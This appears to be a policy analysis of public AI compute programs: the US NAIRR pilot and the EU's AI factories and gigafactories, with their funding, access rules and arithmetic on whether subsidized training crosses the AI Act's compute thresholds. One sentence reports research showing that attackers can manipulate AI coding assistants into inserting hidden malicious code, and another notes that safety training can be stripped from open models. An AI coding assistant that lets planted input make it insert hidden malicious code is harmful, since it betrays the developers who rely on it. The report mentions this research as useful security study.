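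A rough update is possible from the chips that Michael and Middelkoop listed in September 2025. The 1,360 H100-class chips can each perform about 10^15 operations per second. There were also 872 A100s, at 3.12 × 10^14 each. Together they come to about

1,360 × 10^15 + 872 × 3.12 × 10^14 ≈ 1.6 × 10^18 operations per second.

That is less than half of CSET's total with Summit and more than three times the total without it. Some of the growth came from adding older university machines to the pilot rather than from buying new ones. The figure leaves out donated cloud time and specialized AI hardware.

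Even with Summit excluded, the pilot probably fell further behind. CSET assessed the resources available in April 2024, and public capacity grew threefold in the roughly 17 months between then and the later list. The training compute of the largest models would have grown nearly tenfold over the same period if it grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates. The comparison is imperfect because a developer can also increase training compute by running its machines for longer, but no plausible correction would show the gap narrowing.

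User counts don't measure how much compute each project receives. If the number of projects doubles and the amount of compute stays the same, each project gets half as much on average, but the published total still looks like success. The totals also count a student with 20 hours on a GPU the same as a member of a team with 50,000. They do show that researchers in every state want the service and that NSF can deliver it to many of them.

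The allocations can still be useful despite a wider gap. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette used pilot resources to investigate whether attackers could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code, and found that they could. Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric is using the pilot to help scientists examine the internal computations of large language models. Both projects are the kind of independent research that supporters of public compute had in mind, and neither requires training a model as large as those of the leading companies.

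NSF says many teams would have found their work difficult or impossible without the pilot. This is plausible, but applicants have an incentive to say so, and some would have found other machines. NSF could test the claim by tracking applicants whose proposals reviewers liked but the pilot could not support. If they published much less than those who received compute, that would be far better evidence of the program's value than a count of users. NSF has asked the operations center to develop measures of success, so there is still time to collect this data.

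## Program records and outside reviews of the EU's AI factories

The NAIRR pilot mostly shares computers that agencies, universities and companies already had. The EU's AI factories also started with existing supercomputers, but EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, is buying many new ones for them. By December 2026, several large machines were running and others were on order. No sites had yet been chosen for the gigafactories, which would be several times larger.

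### Nineteen factories and their machines

EuroHPC invited supercomputing centers to apply as hosts in September 2024 and kept the calls open until the end of 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Factories calls* (2024). It had chosen thirteen sites by the fall of 2025 and added six more that October, in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain. There are also thirteen smaller "antennas", through which the Commission intends to widen regional access, according to The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules*.

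*High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories*, a set of official slides from March 2026, lists 15 new AI supercomputers and one major upgrade for this network. Officials expected the factories and antennas to open gradually during 2026 and AI computing capacity in Europe to grow fivefold. The slides give no starting figure, so the fivefold increase is hard to check.

Interface and the Brussels think tank CEPS studied the first thirteen factories in late 2025. The chip counts below come from their reports, Interface's *The European Union's AI Factories* (2025) and CEPS's *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (Kyosovska and Renda, 2025). The rollout dates are also from 2025 and may have slipped since.

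| Machine or site | Country | AI chips | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| JUPITER | Germany | About 24,000 Nvidia GH200 | Running |
| LUMI | Finland | About 11,900 AMD MI250X | Running |
| MareNostrum 5 | Spain | 4,480 Nvidia Hopper | Running, with an AI upgrade planned |
| LISA, an upgrade to Leonardo | Italy | No figure | Running |
| IT4LIA | Italy | More than 20,000 | Several systems, planned for 2025–2027 |
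| MeluXina-AI | Luxembourg | At least 2,100 | Planned for 2025–2026 |
| Alice Recoque | France | No figure | Due in 2027 |
| NLAIF | Apparently the Netherlands | No figure | EuroHPC was seeking a supplier in 2026 |

JUPITER ranked fifth in the November 2026 TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). LISA appeared on the list for the first time. The same press release says Alice Recoque will arrive in 2027, but in July EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches AI Gigafactories call* (2026) had counted it among 12 supercomputers "already deployed". The July count was probably one too high, because the November statement is newer and more specific.

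Interface points out that a high TOP500 ranking is a poor measure of AI capacity, because not all of the factories' hardware is designed for AI. The machines also run other work, such as scientific simulations. JUPITER, the largest, has about an eighth as many AI chips as xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, which Interface reports has 200,000.

### How much money the factories have

According to the official slides, the factories and antennas have "mobilised" €2.6 billion. The term is vague, but the total probably includes national as well as EU contributions, and EuroHPC has not necessarily spent the money yet.

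In the March 2026 slides, about €10 billion is the total for all supercomputing infrastructure and AI factories from 2021 to 2027, including machines EuroHPC bought before anyone proposed an AI factory. Interface describes the €10 billion as already invested in AI factories. The €2.6 billion is therefore the better measure of what the new program has added. It is still far more than the $30 million Congress provided for the NAIRR in fiscal 2026, although NSF pays for many of the American machines through other budgets.

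### How companies and researchers apply

Start-ups, smaller companies and researchers can use the AI factories free of charge. EuroHPC has separate access routes for industry and science, and their waiting times are very different.

| Route | Intended users | Allocation | Target time for a decision or access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies | Use of one section of a machine | 2 working days |
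| Fast lane | Companies | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours, for at most 3 months | 4 working days |
| Large scale | Companies | More than 50,000 GPU-hours, for 3, 6 or 12 months | 10 working days |
| AI and data-intensive | Scientists | Fixed amount for 12 months | 1 month of review |
| Regular | Scientists with large projects of any kind | 12 months | 4 months of review |
| Extreme scale | Scientists with the largest projects | 12 months | 6 months of review |

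The rules as written give start-ups the "privileged access" that Margrethe Vestager promised in January 2024. A company that requests 50,000 GPU-hours should receive them within a week, while an American professor who requests the same amount from the NAIRR pilot may wait three months for an answer.

Fifty thousand GPU-hours would keep about 23 chips busy for three months, enough to adapt an existing model or test an idea. It is less than a seventh of the 370,000 GPU-hours for the billion-parameter model in the European Commission's guidelines. A company training even a small general-purpose model from scratch would therefore have to use the large-scale route. The machines could supply many such projects, since JUPITER's 24,000 chips deliver 50,000 GPU-hours in a little over two hours.

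All the times in the table are targets. The slides do not include actual waiting times, the split of hours between start-ups and universities, or the amount of idle capacity. These figures would show whether the priority for start-ups works in practice. If university scientists still get most of the hours, the fast lane has changed the access rules more than it has changed who uses the machines. Idle machines would mean that the problem is a lack of demand, which buying more chips will not fix.

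Before the factories existed, the European Court of Auditors criticized vague and outdated investment targets and weak tracking of results in a 2024 report on EU support for AI, according to heise online's *EU Court of Auditors*. A count of sites or chips would not address that criticism, because it measures what governments bought rather than the results.

### Good machines for research, less so for business

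Interface concludes that the factories suit researchers who train medium-sized models but are not enough to boost commercial AI across the EU. Its evidence is about who runs the factories, where they are and which industries they claim to serve.

Universities and research institutes dominate the partnerships. Interface found that only two of the thirteen, in Spain and Finland, had no academic or research partner, though the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which hosts the Spanish one, is itself a research institution. Slightly more than half had a private-sector or business-support partner. Only three offered introductions to investors or other funders, and one paid for proofs of concept.

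Most factories also try to serve a wide range of sectors, with nine of the thirteen covering at least five. Only HammerHAI in Stuttgart, a region known for its car industry, focuses entirely on the local strengths of engineering and manufacturing.

Even a start-up that is granted computing time may outgrow the program. Allocations last at most twelve months, after which a company has to apply again and wait, whereas a commercial cloud provider will sell it more capacity at any time. Interface expects companies to use the factories for prototypes and for fine-tuning existing models, then move to private providers. It recommends planning for that move, with "off-ramps" to large cloud companies for successful models.

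That recommendation is sensible, but it exposes a conflict between two of the policy's aims. The Commission wants the factories to help start-ups grow and to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology. A start-up that succeeds on a public machine and then moves to Amazon or Microsoft serves only the first aim.

The study's weakness is that it infers results from how the factories are organized. Start-ups can apply to a factory even if no trade association sits on its board, and a consortium made up mostly of academics may still serve companies well. Interface published the study in October 2025, when some factories were only beginning to offer services, so it could hardly have measured their results. Its findings give reasons to expect low commercial use but don't prove it.

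Researchers have shown that the machines can train useful models. They used LUMI and JUPITER to train TildeOpen, a language model with more than 30 billion parameters. Researchers in Switzerland, which has no AI factory in the group of thirteen, trained an open model with 70 billion parameters on Alps, a public supercomputer with fewer than half as many chips as JUPITER. Both models are solid results for public research, but they aren't evidence of what the typical user achieves.

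### Whether the factories are in the right places

Kyosovska and Renda ask in their subtitle whether the factories will be "sanctuaries of innovation, or cathedrals in the desert". They compared the thirteen locations with Europe's strongest AI regions, ranking regions by scientific publications, patents and venture capital for AI start-ups from 2021 to mid-2025. They also included data on job vacancies and electricity prices.

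Reviewers found that most of the factories were outside the leading AI regions. The regions with factories also cooperated little with each other, although EuroHPC wants the sites to work as one network. Only the Swedish and Finnish factories had electricity prices comparable to those in the United States and China.

Interface reached a milder conclusion using the EU's regional innovation scoreboard. Five of the thirteen factories are in "leading" regions, four in "strong" ones and four in moderate or emerging ones. But Interface found only two in or near major centers of AI talent such as Paris and Barcelona. The two studies are compatible, because a region can be innovative overall without having many AI companies.

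EuroHPC plans to deal with distance by connecting the sites. The slides describe a federated network that gives users secure access across borders, and the antennas would bring help to places without a large machine. This is a reasonable solution for computing time itself, because a start-up in Paris can log in to a computer in Jülich, and the chips' location matters little to the company.

Remote access helps less with a factory's other services, because advice, training and introductions to partners work better when companies are nearby. It also doesn't reduce electricity prices, which EuroHPC and the host countries have to pay wherever the users are.

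EuroHPC's funding model makes scattered sites likely, because host countries cover at least half the cost and few governments would pay for a computer in another country's AI hub. Concentrating the machines around Paris might have produced more start-ups per euro, but it would probably have raised less money in total.

Kyosovska and Renda's other main worry is chip supply, since the factories rely mostly on Nvidia. Their recommendations are to buy from more suppliers, prioritize open-source designs and invest in methods that don't need GPUs. They also propose pairing the factories with dedicated research on trustworthy AI. The 2024 amendment already limits access to "trustworthy and ethical" projects, but that condition doesn't create a research program. Their proposal would connect public compute to the aims of the AI Act more directly than the current rules do.

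### From factories to gigafactories

Von der Leyen announced the gigafactories at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, soon after American companies presented Stargate, a $500 billion data center project. She initially planned three to five sites. By October, EuroHPC had 76 expressions of interest.

Regulation 2026/150, the January 2026 extension of EuroHPC's rules, defines a gigafactory as a site with at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips as the most powerful existing AI factory. EuroHPC opened the call for tenders on July 30, 2026. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called access to computing power on this scale "a strategic necessity for Europe", according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

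The call would support up to seven sites of two sizes. Each would open with a smaller first phase and expand later. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) sets these terms:

| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum chips in the first phase | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site in the first phase | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
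| Possible EU money per site for expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

Only the three large AI gigafactories must house at least 100,000 chips, and only after expansion. A medium site could open with 25,000, barely more than JUPITER has now. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) wrongly reported that every site would house at least 100,000.

The minimums are also in "H100 equivalents", so a consortium that buys newer, faster chips can meet them with fewer. This is a fairer measure than a simple count, but it makes the sites less impressive by the standards of 2028, when the H100 will be a six-year-old design.

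### How much of the €30 billion is committed

The publicized total for the gigafactories is €30 billion, made up of €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion that the Commission hopes to attract from private investors. Sedlák notes in *Sliby vs. realita* that the Commission originally planned to invest €20 billion.

The EU is due to provide up to €5 billion, half of the public money, but has committed only the first €1 billion, under the budget that ends in 2027. The other €4 billion depends on the next seven-year budget, which the member states and Parliament have not yet agreed. National governments must at least match each EU contribution. If they match the first €1 billion, committed public money will total about €2 billion, a fifth of the planned public total and roughly a fifteenth of the headline figure.

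Even that €2 billion was still incomplete in the fall. On November 5, EuroHPC extended the deadline for the medium sites so that member states could finish their budget procedures and submit commitments, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). Eighteen countries had signed the joint purchasing agreement by then, but signing did not settle how much each would pay.

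A further limit could keep EU spending below the €5 billion. The EU's contribution to a site cannot exceed 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion, a large site would therefore have to spend

€1 billion / 0.17 ≈ €5.9 billion

on equipment. EuroHPC estimates that a whole gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion, including its buildings. A consortium that spent €5 billion on equipment could receive at most €850 million from the EU. The €5 billion is best understood as a ceiling that only unusually expensive projects would reach.

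### Buying computing time in advance

Under Regulation 2026/150, governments could support a gigafactory either by helping pay for the computers or by promising to buy computing time worth the same amount, and EuroHPC chose the second option.

A winning consortium has to raise all the money for construction itself. It has up to 18 months from signing the contract to open the first phase, and the site must pass EuroHPC's technical audit. The EU and the participating countries start paying only after that, in regular installments over five years. In return, they get a guaranteed share of the computing time for researchers, public bodies and companies.

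The main advantage for taxpayers is that they pay nothing if the site never opens. The consortium, in turn, can show the contract to a bank when seeking a loan. But if national governments only matched the EU, public purchases would cover at most about a third of the equipment cost and none of the construction cost directly, so the site needs other large customers.

In the first phase, half of the computing time that governments buy at the medium sites and 40% at the large ones must go to ready-to-use services, such as access to models already trained by others. EuroHPC expects these services to be most useful to public administrations and smaller companies. The rest of the time would go to platforms on which users build and train their own models.

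Much of the first public purchase would pay for running models rather than training them, although officials present the gigafactories as places to train Europe's largest models. A public user who wants to train a very large model can ask for a single block of capacity, but the consortium must provide it only "on a best-efforts basis". Commercial customers will use the same machine, and their contracts may take priority.

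The tender also requires gigafactories to comply with the AI Act, which they would have to do anyway. EuroHPC's access rules are stricter about foreign control than about how safely customers develop AI. If a non-EU customer's involvement raises concerns about Europe's security or strategic interests, a public oversight body must approve the contract.

### Open Future's objection

Open Future, a digital policy group, argues in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that seeking guaranteed purchases leads Europe back to the companies it wants to depend on less. A gigafactory needs large customers from the day it opens, and European demand may not be big enough. The tender therefore allows hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to act as anchor customers. They could resell their share of the capacity to their own users, and those services would be exempt from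 some of the sovereignty rules that apply to the rest of the site.

Open Future cites the Commission's research on the data center market, which found that operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return. Investors in a gigafactory would have the same incentive.

EuroHPC requires that a company or public body under European control lead each consortium, that staff inside the EU run the critical systems, and that bidders present a timetable for attracting a wider range of European customers. User screening applies to the whole site, including any capacity that a hyperscaler resells. These rules would make it difficult for an American company to control a gigafactory, but one could still have influence as its most important customer, because a site that depends on one customer for much of its income has to consider what that customer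 wants.

In *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (March 2026), the European AI Forum told EuroHPC's board that it fully supported the gigafactories but wanted the selection process to protect European sovereignty. The forum says it represents more than 3,000 companies.

Open Future also questions the demand forecast behind the plan. The EU is building very large sites before the customers exist, betting that European AI will develop in a direction that needs them. Interface's figures give some reason for doubt, since only about 13.5% of European businesses used AI in 2024. The study also found a gap between the factories, which suit early experiments, and the gigafactories, which suit the handful of companies able to train very large models. Neither would serve a growing company in between well.

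AI use has risen quickly since then, and the chips can run models as well as train them, so the sites may find customers that nobody predicted in 2025. If they don't, the purchase guarantee limits the damage. Governments would owe five years of payments for computing time they might struggle to use, but private investors would lose much more.

Buying in advance does not reduce dependence on American chips. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* (2026) reports that the Commission signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the consortia get hardware. This partly follows Kyosovska and Renda's advice to use more suppliers, though all three companies are American. The tender encourages European chips in the expansion phase but does not require them.

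### Bidders and moving deadlines

In October 2025, officials still planned to choose the gigafactories by the end of that year. But even the call slipped, first to "February 2026 or later", according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, then to the spring, and finally to July.

EuroHPC has also moved the deadline for bids, first from November 12, 2026, to December 3. In November it gave bidders for the medium sites until February 4, 2027. At the end of that month, El Derecho carried a Europa Press report that the deadline for the large sites had moved to December 30 to give bidders more time to prepare.

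Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on October 22 that the Commission had received no bids before it first extended the deadline. This is weak evidence that nobody was interested, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies have little reason to submit a complicated tender early.

Several groups have said publicly that they intend to compete. Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid in mid-November (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). In Spain, a consortium of the national and Catalan governments, Banco Santander, the construction company ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing is backing a large site. In Czechia, the telecommunications company České Radiokomunikace wants to expand a data center it is building near Prague.

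Jan Kavalírek, who handles regulation for the Czech company's project, told Sedlák that another unexpected delay did not look very professional and that Europe needed action rather than more paperwork. He was complaining about how badly the tender was run. He did not suggest that the EU owed companies the computers in return for accepting the AI Act, as one would expect if companies had made such a bargain.

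The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027 and construction to begin that year. In July, Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the date the sites would start operating. Bids for the large sites are not due until December 30, 2026, and a consortium that took the full 18 months allowed by its contract would have to sign by the end of that month to open on time. The first gigafactories can still open by mid-2028 if their builders work faster than the contract requires, as a company expanding an existing data center might. The medium sites have even less time because their bids are due in February.

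## Whether subsidized compute stays below the thresholds

The case for treating large and small projects differently depends on public compute supporting work well below the frontier, with only a few rich companies crossing a compute threshold. Simple arithmetic can test this, because a chip's speed and the size of an allocation roughly determine how much training a recipient can do.

### Three cases

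The estimate multiplies four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds.

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips actually achieve. The calculations below assume a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about right for an Nvidia H100, and 40% utilization. One GPU-hour then yields

10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP,

so a developer needs about 6.9 million GPU-hours to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 and about 69 million to reach the American 10^26.

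A start-up that gets 50,000 GPU-hours through EuroHPC's fast lane can do about 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP of training, or 0.7% of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An entire AI factory with 25,000 chips would reach that threshold in about 12 days. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips would reach it in about three days and could reach 10^26 FLOP in 29 days.

| Utilization | 50,000 GPU-hours | 25,000 chips to 10^25 | 100,000 chips to 10^25 | 100,000 chips to 10^26 |
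|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP | 23 days | 5.8 days | 58 days |
| 40% | 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 12 days | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 60% | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 7.7 days | 1.9 days | 19 days |

The type of chip matters as much as utilization. Older A100s have about a third of the assumed peak speed, so they would take about three times as long to reach a threshold. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), every operation counts equally, whatever its precision, so 8-bit training can reach the threshold in as little as half the time. But even with twice the peak speed and 60% utilization, 50,000 GPU-hours would be only about 2% of the EU threshold.

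### What EuroHPC's rules allow

JUPITER's main section has 5,884 nodes with four Nvidia GH200 chips each, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Épül a Jupiter, Európa első exascale gépe* (2026). Those 23,536 chips could reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over 12 days and 10^26 in about four months. EuroHPC manages up to half the time on its larger machines (EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*). Half of JUPITER's time for a year would be about 103 million GPU-hours, enough to pass even the American threshold.

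No ordinary user gets close to that much compute. IT4I's *Access to the EuroHPC JU Supercomputers* (2025), a presentation by the Czech national supercomputing center, gives the limits for each access route. Some limits are in node-hours, which the table converts to chip-hours at four chips per node.

| Route | Largest allocation | Training compute at 40% | Share of EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
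| Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | 7.2 × 10^21 FLOP | 0.07% |
| Fast lane | 50,000 GPU-hours | 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 0.7% |
| AI for science | 360,000 GPU-hours | 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP | 5% |
| Regular, on JUPITER | 880,000 GPU-hours | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 13% |
| Large scale | 2.4 million GPU-hours | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 35% |
| Extreme scale, if all on JUPITER | 12 million GPU-hours | 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP | 173% |

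Only the extreme-scale route could take a user past the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It covers JUPITER, as LUMI's *EuroHPC JU Extreme Scale call open* confirms, and is open to companies as well as scientists. But the limit of three million node-hours applies to the route in general, and EuroHPC may never give one project that much time on JUPITER, which would be about 6% of the machine's annual capacity. The regular route had 527,040 JUPITER node-hours for all applicants combined, about 30% of what one run at the EU threshold would need.

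The large-scale limit also varies by machine. A copy of the 2026 call in Granted's *EuroHPC JU Large Scale Access to AI Factories for Industrial AI Innovation* gives a ceiling of 4.6 million GPU-hours per project on MareNostrum 5 and a monthly cap of 339,000, so a company could use at most 4.1 million in the twelve months allowed. That is about 59% of the EU threshold. Crossing the threshold with 16-bit training would require 68% utilization, above the usual range for language models.

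At the time of that listing, applicants could not get new allocations on MareNostrum or LUMI's GPU section because of "exceptionally high demand". This is some evidence against the worry that the AI factories will go unused, though it doesn't show who was using the machines. The published ceilings are therefore also a poor guide to what a typical company receives.

Competitions have given out larger amounts, but usually to several winners. According to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*, the four winners of the 2023 Large AI Grand Challenge shared eight million GPU-hours on LUMI and Leonardo. If the GPUs ran at the speed of an A100, an equal share would come to about 9% of the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Scientific Computing World reported that Germany's Gauss AI Compute Competition offered roughly 15 million GPU-hours on JUPITER. A single project would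 have needed nearly half of those hours to reach the EU threshold.

A public project has already come close. In slides on academic language models, Ciccone (2025) gives 15 trillion training tokens for a pair of multilingual models, the larger of which has 70 billion parameters. These match the open Swiss models trained on the Alps supercomputer. The larger one would have taken

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

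almost two-thirds of the EU threshold. Its developers had an unusually large share of a national machine, so they are an exception, but they show that a public team can get this far when the rules let it.

### The American program is too small to reach its threshold

In the United States, hardware limits training runs more than the allocation rules do. A single NAIRR project with all 1,360 H100-class chips and 872 A100s that the pilot listed in September 2025 could do about 2 × 10^25 FLOP of training in a year. That would exceed the European threshold, but reaching the American threshold of 10^26 would take almost five years.

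Actual allocations are much smaller. The request that NAIRR staff present as a good example is for 50,000 GPU-hours, which would yield 0.07% of 10^26 operations. Even a project that received one partner's entire donation of a million GPU-hours would reach only 1.4%. It is therefore safe to assume that compute subsidized by the NAIRR will stay below the threshold unless the program grows a great deal.

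### Below the threshold but no longer far from its purpose

Better algorithms make an allocation below the threshold go further each year. At a threefold annual fall in the compute needed, near the low end of the estimates, a model that took 10^25 FLOP when negotiators agreed on the EU threshold in December 2023 would take, three years later,

10^25 / 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP,

or about 257,000 GPU-hours. A start-up can request more than nine times that through the large-scale route.

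This calculation makes the optimistic assumption that the start-up has the data, staff and techniques of the leading companies. A model equal to the best of 2023 is also far behind the frontier in 2026. But if a regulator is worried about a specific ability that models already had by 2023, the access rules no longer keep that ability out of reach.

### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

The EU has also started deliberately subsidizing training near the threshold. In February 2026 it opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to train one large European model on EuroHPC machines. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) sets a minimum size of 400 billion parameters for the model. The winner gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year, and the model is supposed to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks.

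The number of parameters doesn't determine training compute, which also depends on the number of tokens. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that about 20 tokens per parameter made efficient use of compute. At that ratio, a developer would train a 400-billion-parameter model on eight trillion tokens. If the model were "dense", meaning that it used all its parameters for every token, the total would be

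6 × 4 × 10^11 × 8 × 10^12 ≈ 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP,

nearly twice the EU threshold.

But the Commission asked for efficient designs such as a mixture of experts. This kind of model contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have a huge number of parameters without a correspondingly huge amount of training compute.

In June 2026 the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). The consortium described its early tests on JUPITER that November. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) reports that the test model had 952 billion parameters but used only 32.8 billion per token. By the simple formula, it would need about 51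 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's own worked examples go up to 36 trillion tokens.

The tests also allow a check on the assumed utilization. EUROPA's engineers reached about 1,300 tokens per second on each of 384 chips, which implies

6 × 32.8 × 10^9 × 1,300 ≈ 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second,

or 26% of the chip's peak. They had started at 90 tokens per second, less than 2% of peak. JUPITER's designers built it for science in general, and the links between its nodes are 36 times slower than the link between a GPU and its own processor. A trillion-parameter model has to be spread over many nodes, so its chips waited for data until the engineers rearranged the work. Anyone who had calculated from the machine's theoretical speed would have expected far more training than the first version could deliver.

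The formula probably underestimates the computation in these tests because it omits the part that grows with sequence length, and EUROPA used sequences of up to 65,536 tokens. If every layer of the model attended to the whole sequence, the omitted part could almost equal the rest, and the model would then cross the threshold after fewer than 30 trillion tokens.

Another estimate comes from the size of the prize, which is 2.5% of EuroHPC's overall capacity. Ciccone's approximate chip counts for JUPITER, LUMI, Leonardo and MareNostrum 5 come to the equivalent of about 37,000 H100s, counting each of the slower LUMI and Leonardo chips as a third of an H100. If overall capacity means all the time on those four machines, the prize is about 930 H100s for a year, or 8.1 million GPU-hours.

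| Basis | Training compute from 2.5% of capacity |
|---|---|
| All machine time, 40% utilization | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| All machine time, 26% utilization | 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| EuroHPC's half of the time, 26% utilization | 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

None of these would be enough to train a dense 400-billion-parameter model on 20 tokens per parameter. The mixture-of-experts design needs less compute, which makes the project feasible and may keep the model under the EU threshold. The final count could still be higher, because EuroHPC is adding machines and the consortium may change the design. The count must also include later training and the compute used to generate any private synthetic text. Synthetic text could be important for this model because much less has been written in Maltese or Irish than in English.

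The EU's aims are clearer for the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) lists "large-scale frontier AI training" among their services. A customer using 10,000 chips, a tenth of a fully expanded large site, could reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days.

### Who has the duties for a publicly trained model

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a model, meaning the person or organization that develops the model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under its own name. So neither EuroHPC nor a host site would become the provider just by supplying computing time. A public body can be a provider, though, such as a ministry that pays a company to train a model and then releases it as its own.

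The European Commission says that a consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, but that the consortium itself might be, and it decides case by case. Domyn is therefore the most likely provider of the EUROPA model. Domyn (2026) named itself as the provider of an earlier model in that model's training-data summary.

A provider training on a public machine should find it easy to estimate its training compute in advance, because the allocation limits its GPU-hours. EuroHPC could also check that estimate against its own usage records. Regulators have no such independent source for a company that uses its own data center.

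Many companies will adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original model has systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too.

If the original model was trained with exactly 10^25 FLOP, a third is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 2.3 million GPU-hours, just inside the 2.4 million limit on EuroHPC's large-scale route. The same figure applies if the company can neither find out nor estimate how much compute went into a systemic-risk model, which will often happen because most leading developers keep it secret. A start-up with the largest allocation could therefore take on the heavier duties even though it used only a third of the threshold itself. A fast-lane user,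 with 50,000 GPU-hours, would stay far below this figure.

### How far the research exemption reaches

The act's exemption for research and prototyping depends on what happens to the model, regardless of whether it was publicly funded or developed by a university.

If scientists trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP on JUPITER and then uploaded it for anyone in the EU to download, they would probably lose the exemption, because the Commission treats a first upload to a public repository as placing a model on the market, even if the model is free. It counts internal use that affects people's rights too, so a public agency that used its own model to help decide benefit claims could be covered without releasing it.

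Scientists can argue for a wider exemption because the act refers to supplying a model "in the course of a commercial activity", and a university might say that sharing its research is not commercial. The Commission gave this view some support by dropping several academic and nonprofit models from its worked examples, calling them unrepresentative of models that should be covered. But it was choosing the much lower 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models at the time. Its guidelines also aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the phrase means.

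EUROPA could not rely on the exemption for long, because the Commission expects it to release its model openly. Open-source models below the systemic-risk category are exempt from some documentation duties, though their providers must still have a copyright policy and summarize the training data. If EUROPA's model crossed 10^25, the systemic-risk threshold, EUROPA would lose the open-source exemptions and take on the systemic-risk duties.

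The consortium could contest the classification by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. That argument would be awkward because the consortium won a competition to outperform the state of the art. But it might be true, since the presumption covers any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and by late 2026 the leading companies were using far more.

### Contradiction or European rules for European models

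The EU treats training compute above 10^25 FLOP as a sign of systemic risk, while offering developers machines on which they can exceed that threshold. A critic could call this a contradiction, because taxpayers would be helping to create more models that may endanger public health or security.

But the act regulates such models without trying to limit their number. Governments subsidize railways and medicines while holding them to safety rules, and few people find that inconsistent. Subsidizing frontier models would contradict the act only if the EU exempted the models it paid for, but it made full alignment with the AI Act a condition of the Grand Challenge, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. Announcing the winner, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that Europe could lead in advanced AI "on its own terms". The EU seems to want frontier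 training done under its own rules, as well as to regulate other people's frontier models.

That aim does not fit the theory in which large companies have duties and small users get support. A European consortium could have both duties and support, as could South Korea's national model developers, and a conditional bargain would make the most sense for them. The Grand Challenge comes close to such a bargain by making compliance with the act a condition of the prize, but the winner would have to comply anyway, so it gives up little in return for the compute.

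The Commission wants the winning model to be open, which creates two practical problems even if there is no contradiction. A provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing and reducing its risks after release. But once anyone can download the model's parameters, EUROPA can't withdraw them, and other people can cheaply remove the model's safety training. The consortium would therefore have to do most of its risk reduction before release.

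The other problem is that the Commission would be supervising a project it selected and publicly praised. It alone enforces the act's duties for general-purpose models, so it would have to decide whether EUROPA's compute estimate was sound and its safety work adequate. Officials may well be strict, since a failure by a project they chose would embarrass them, but the same embarrassment would give them a reason to overlook one. An outside evaluation of the model before release would be more convincing than the Commission's own assessment.
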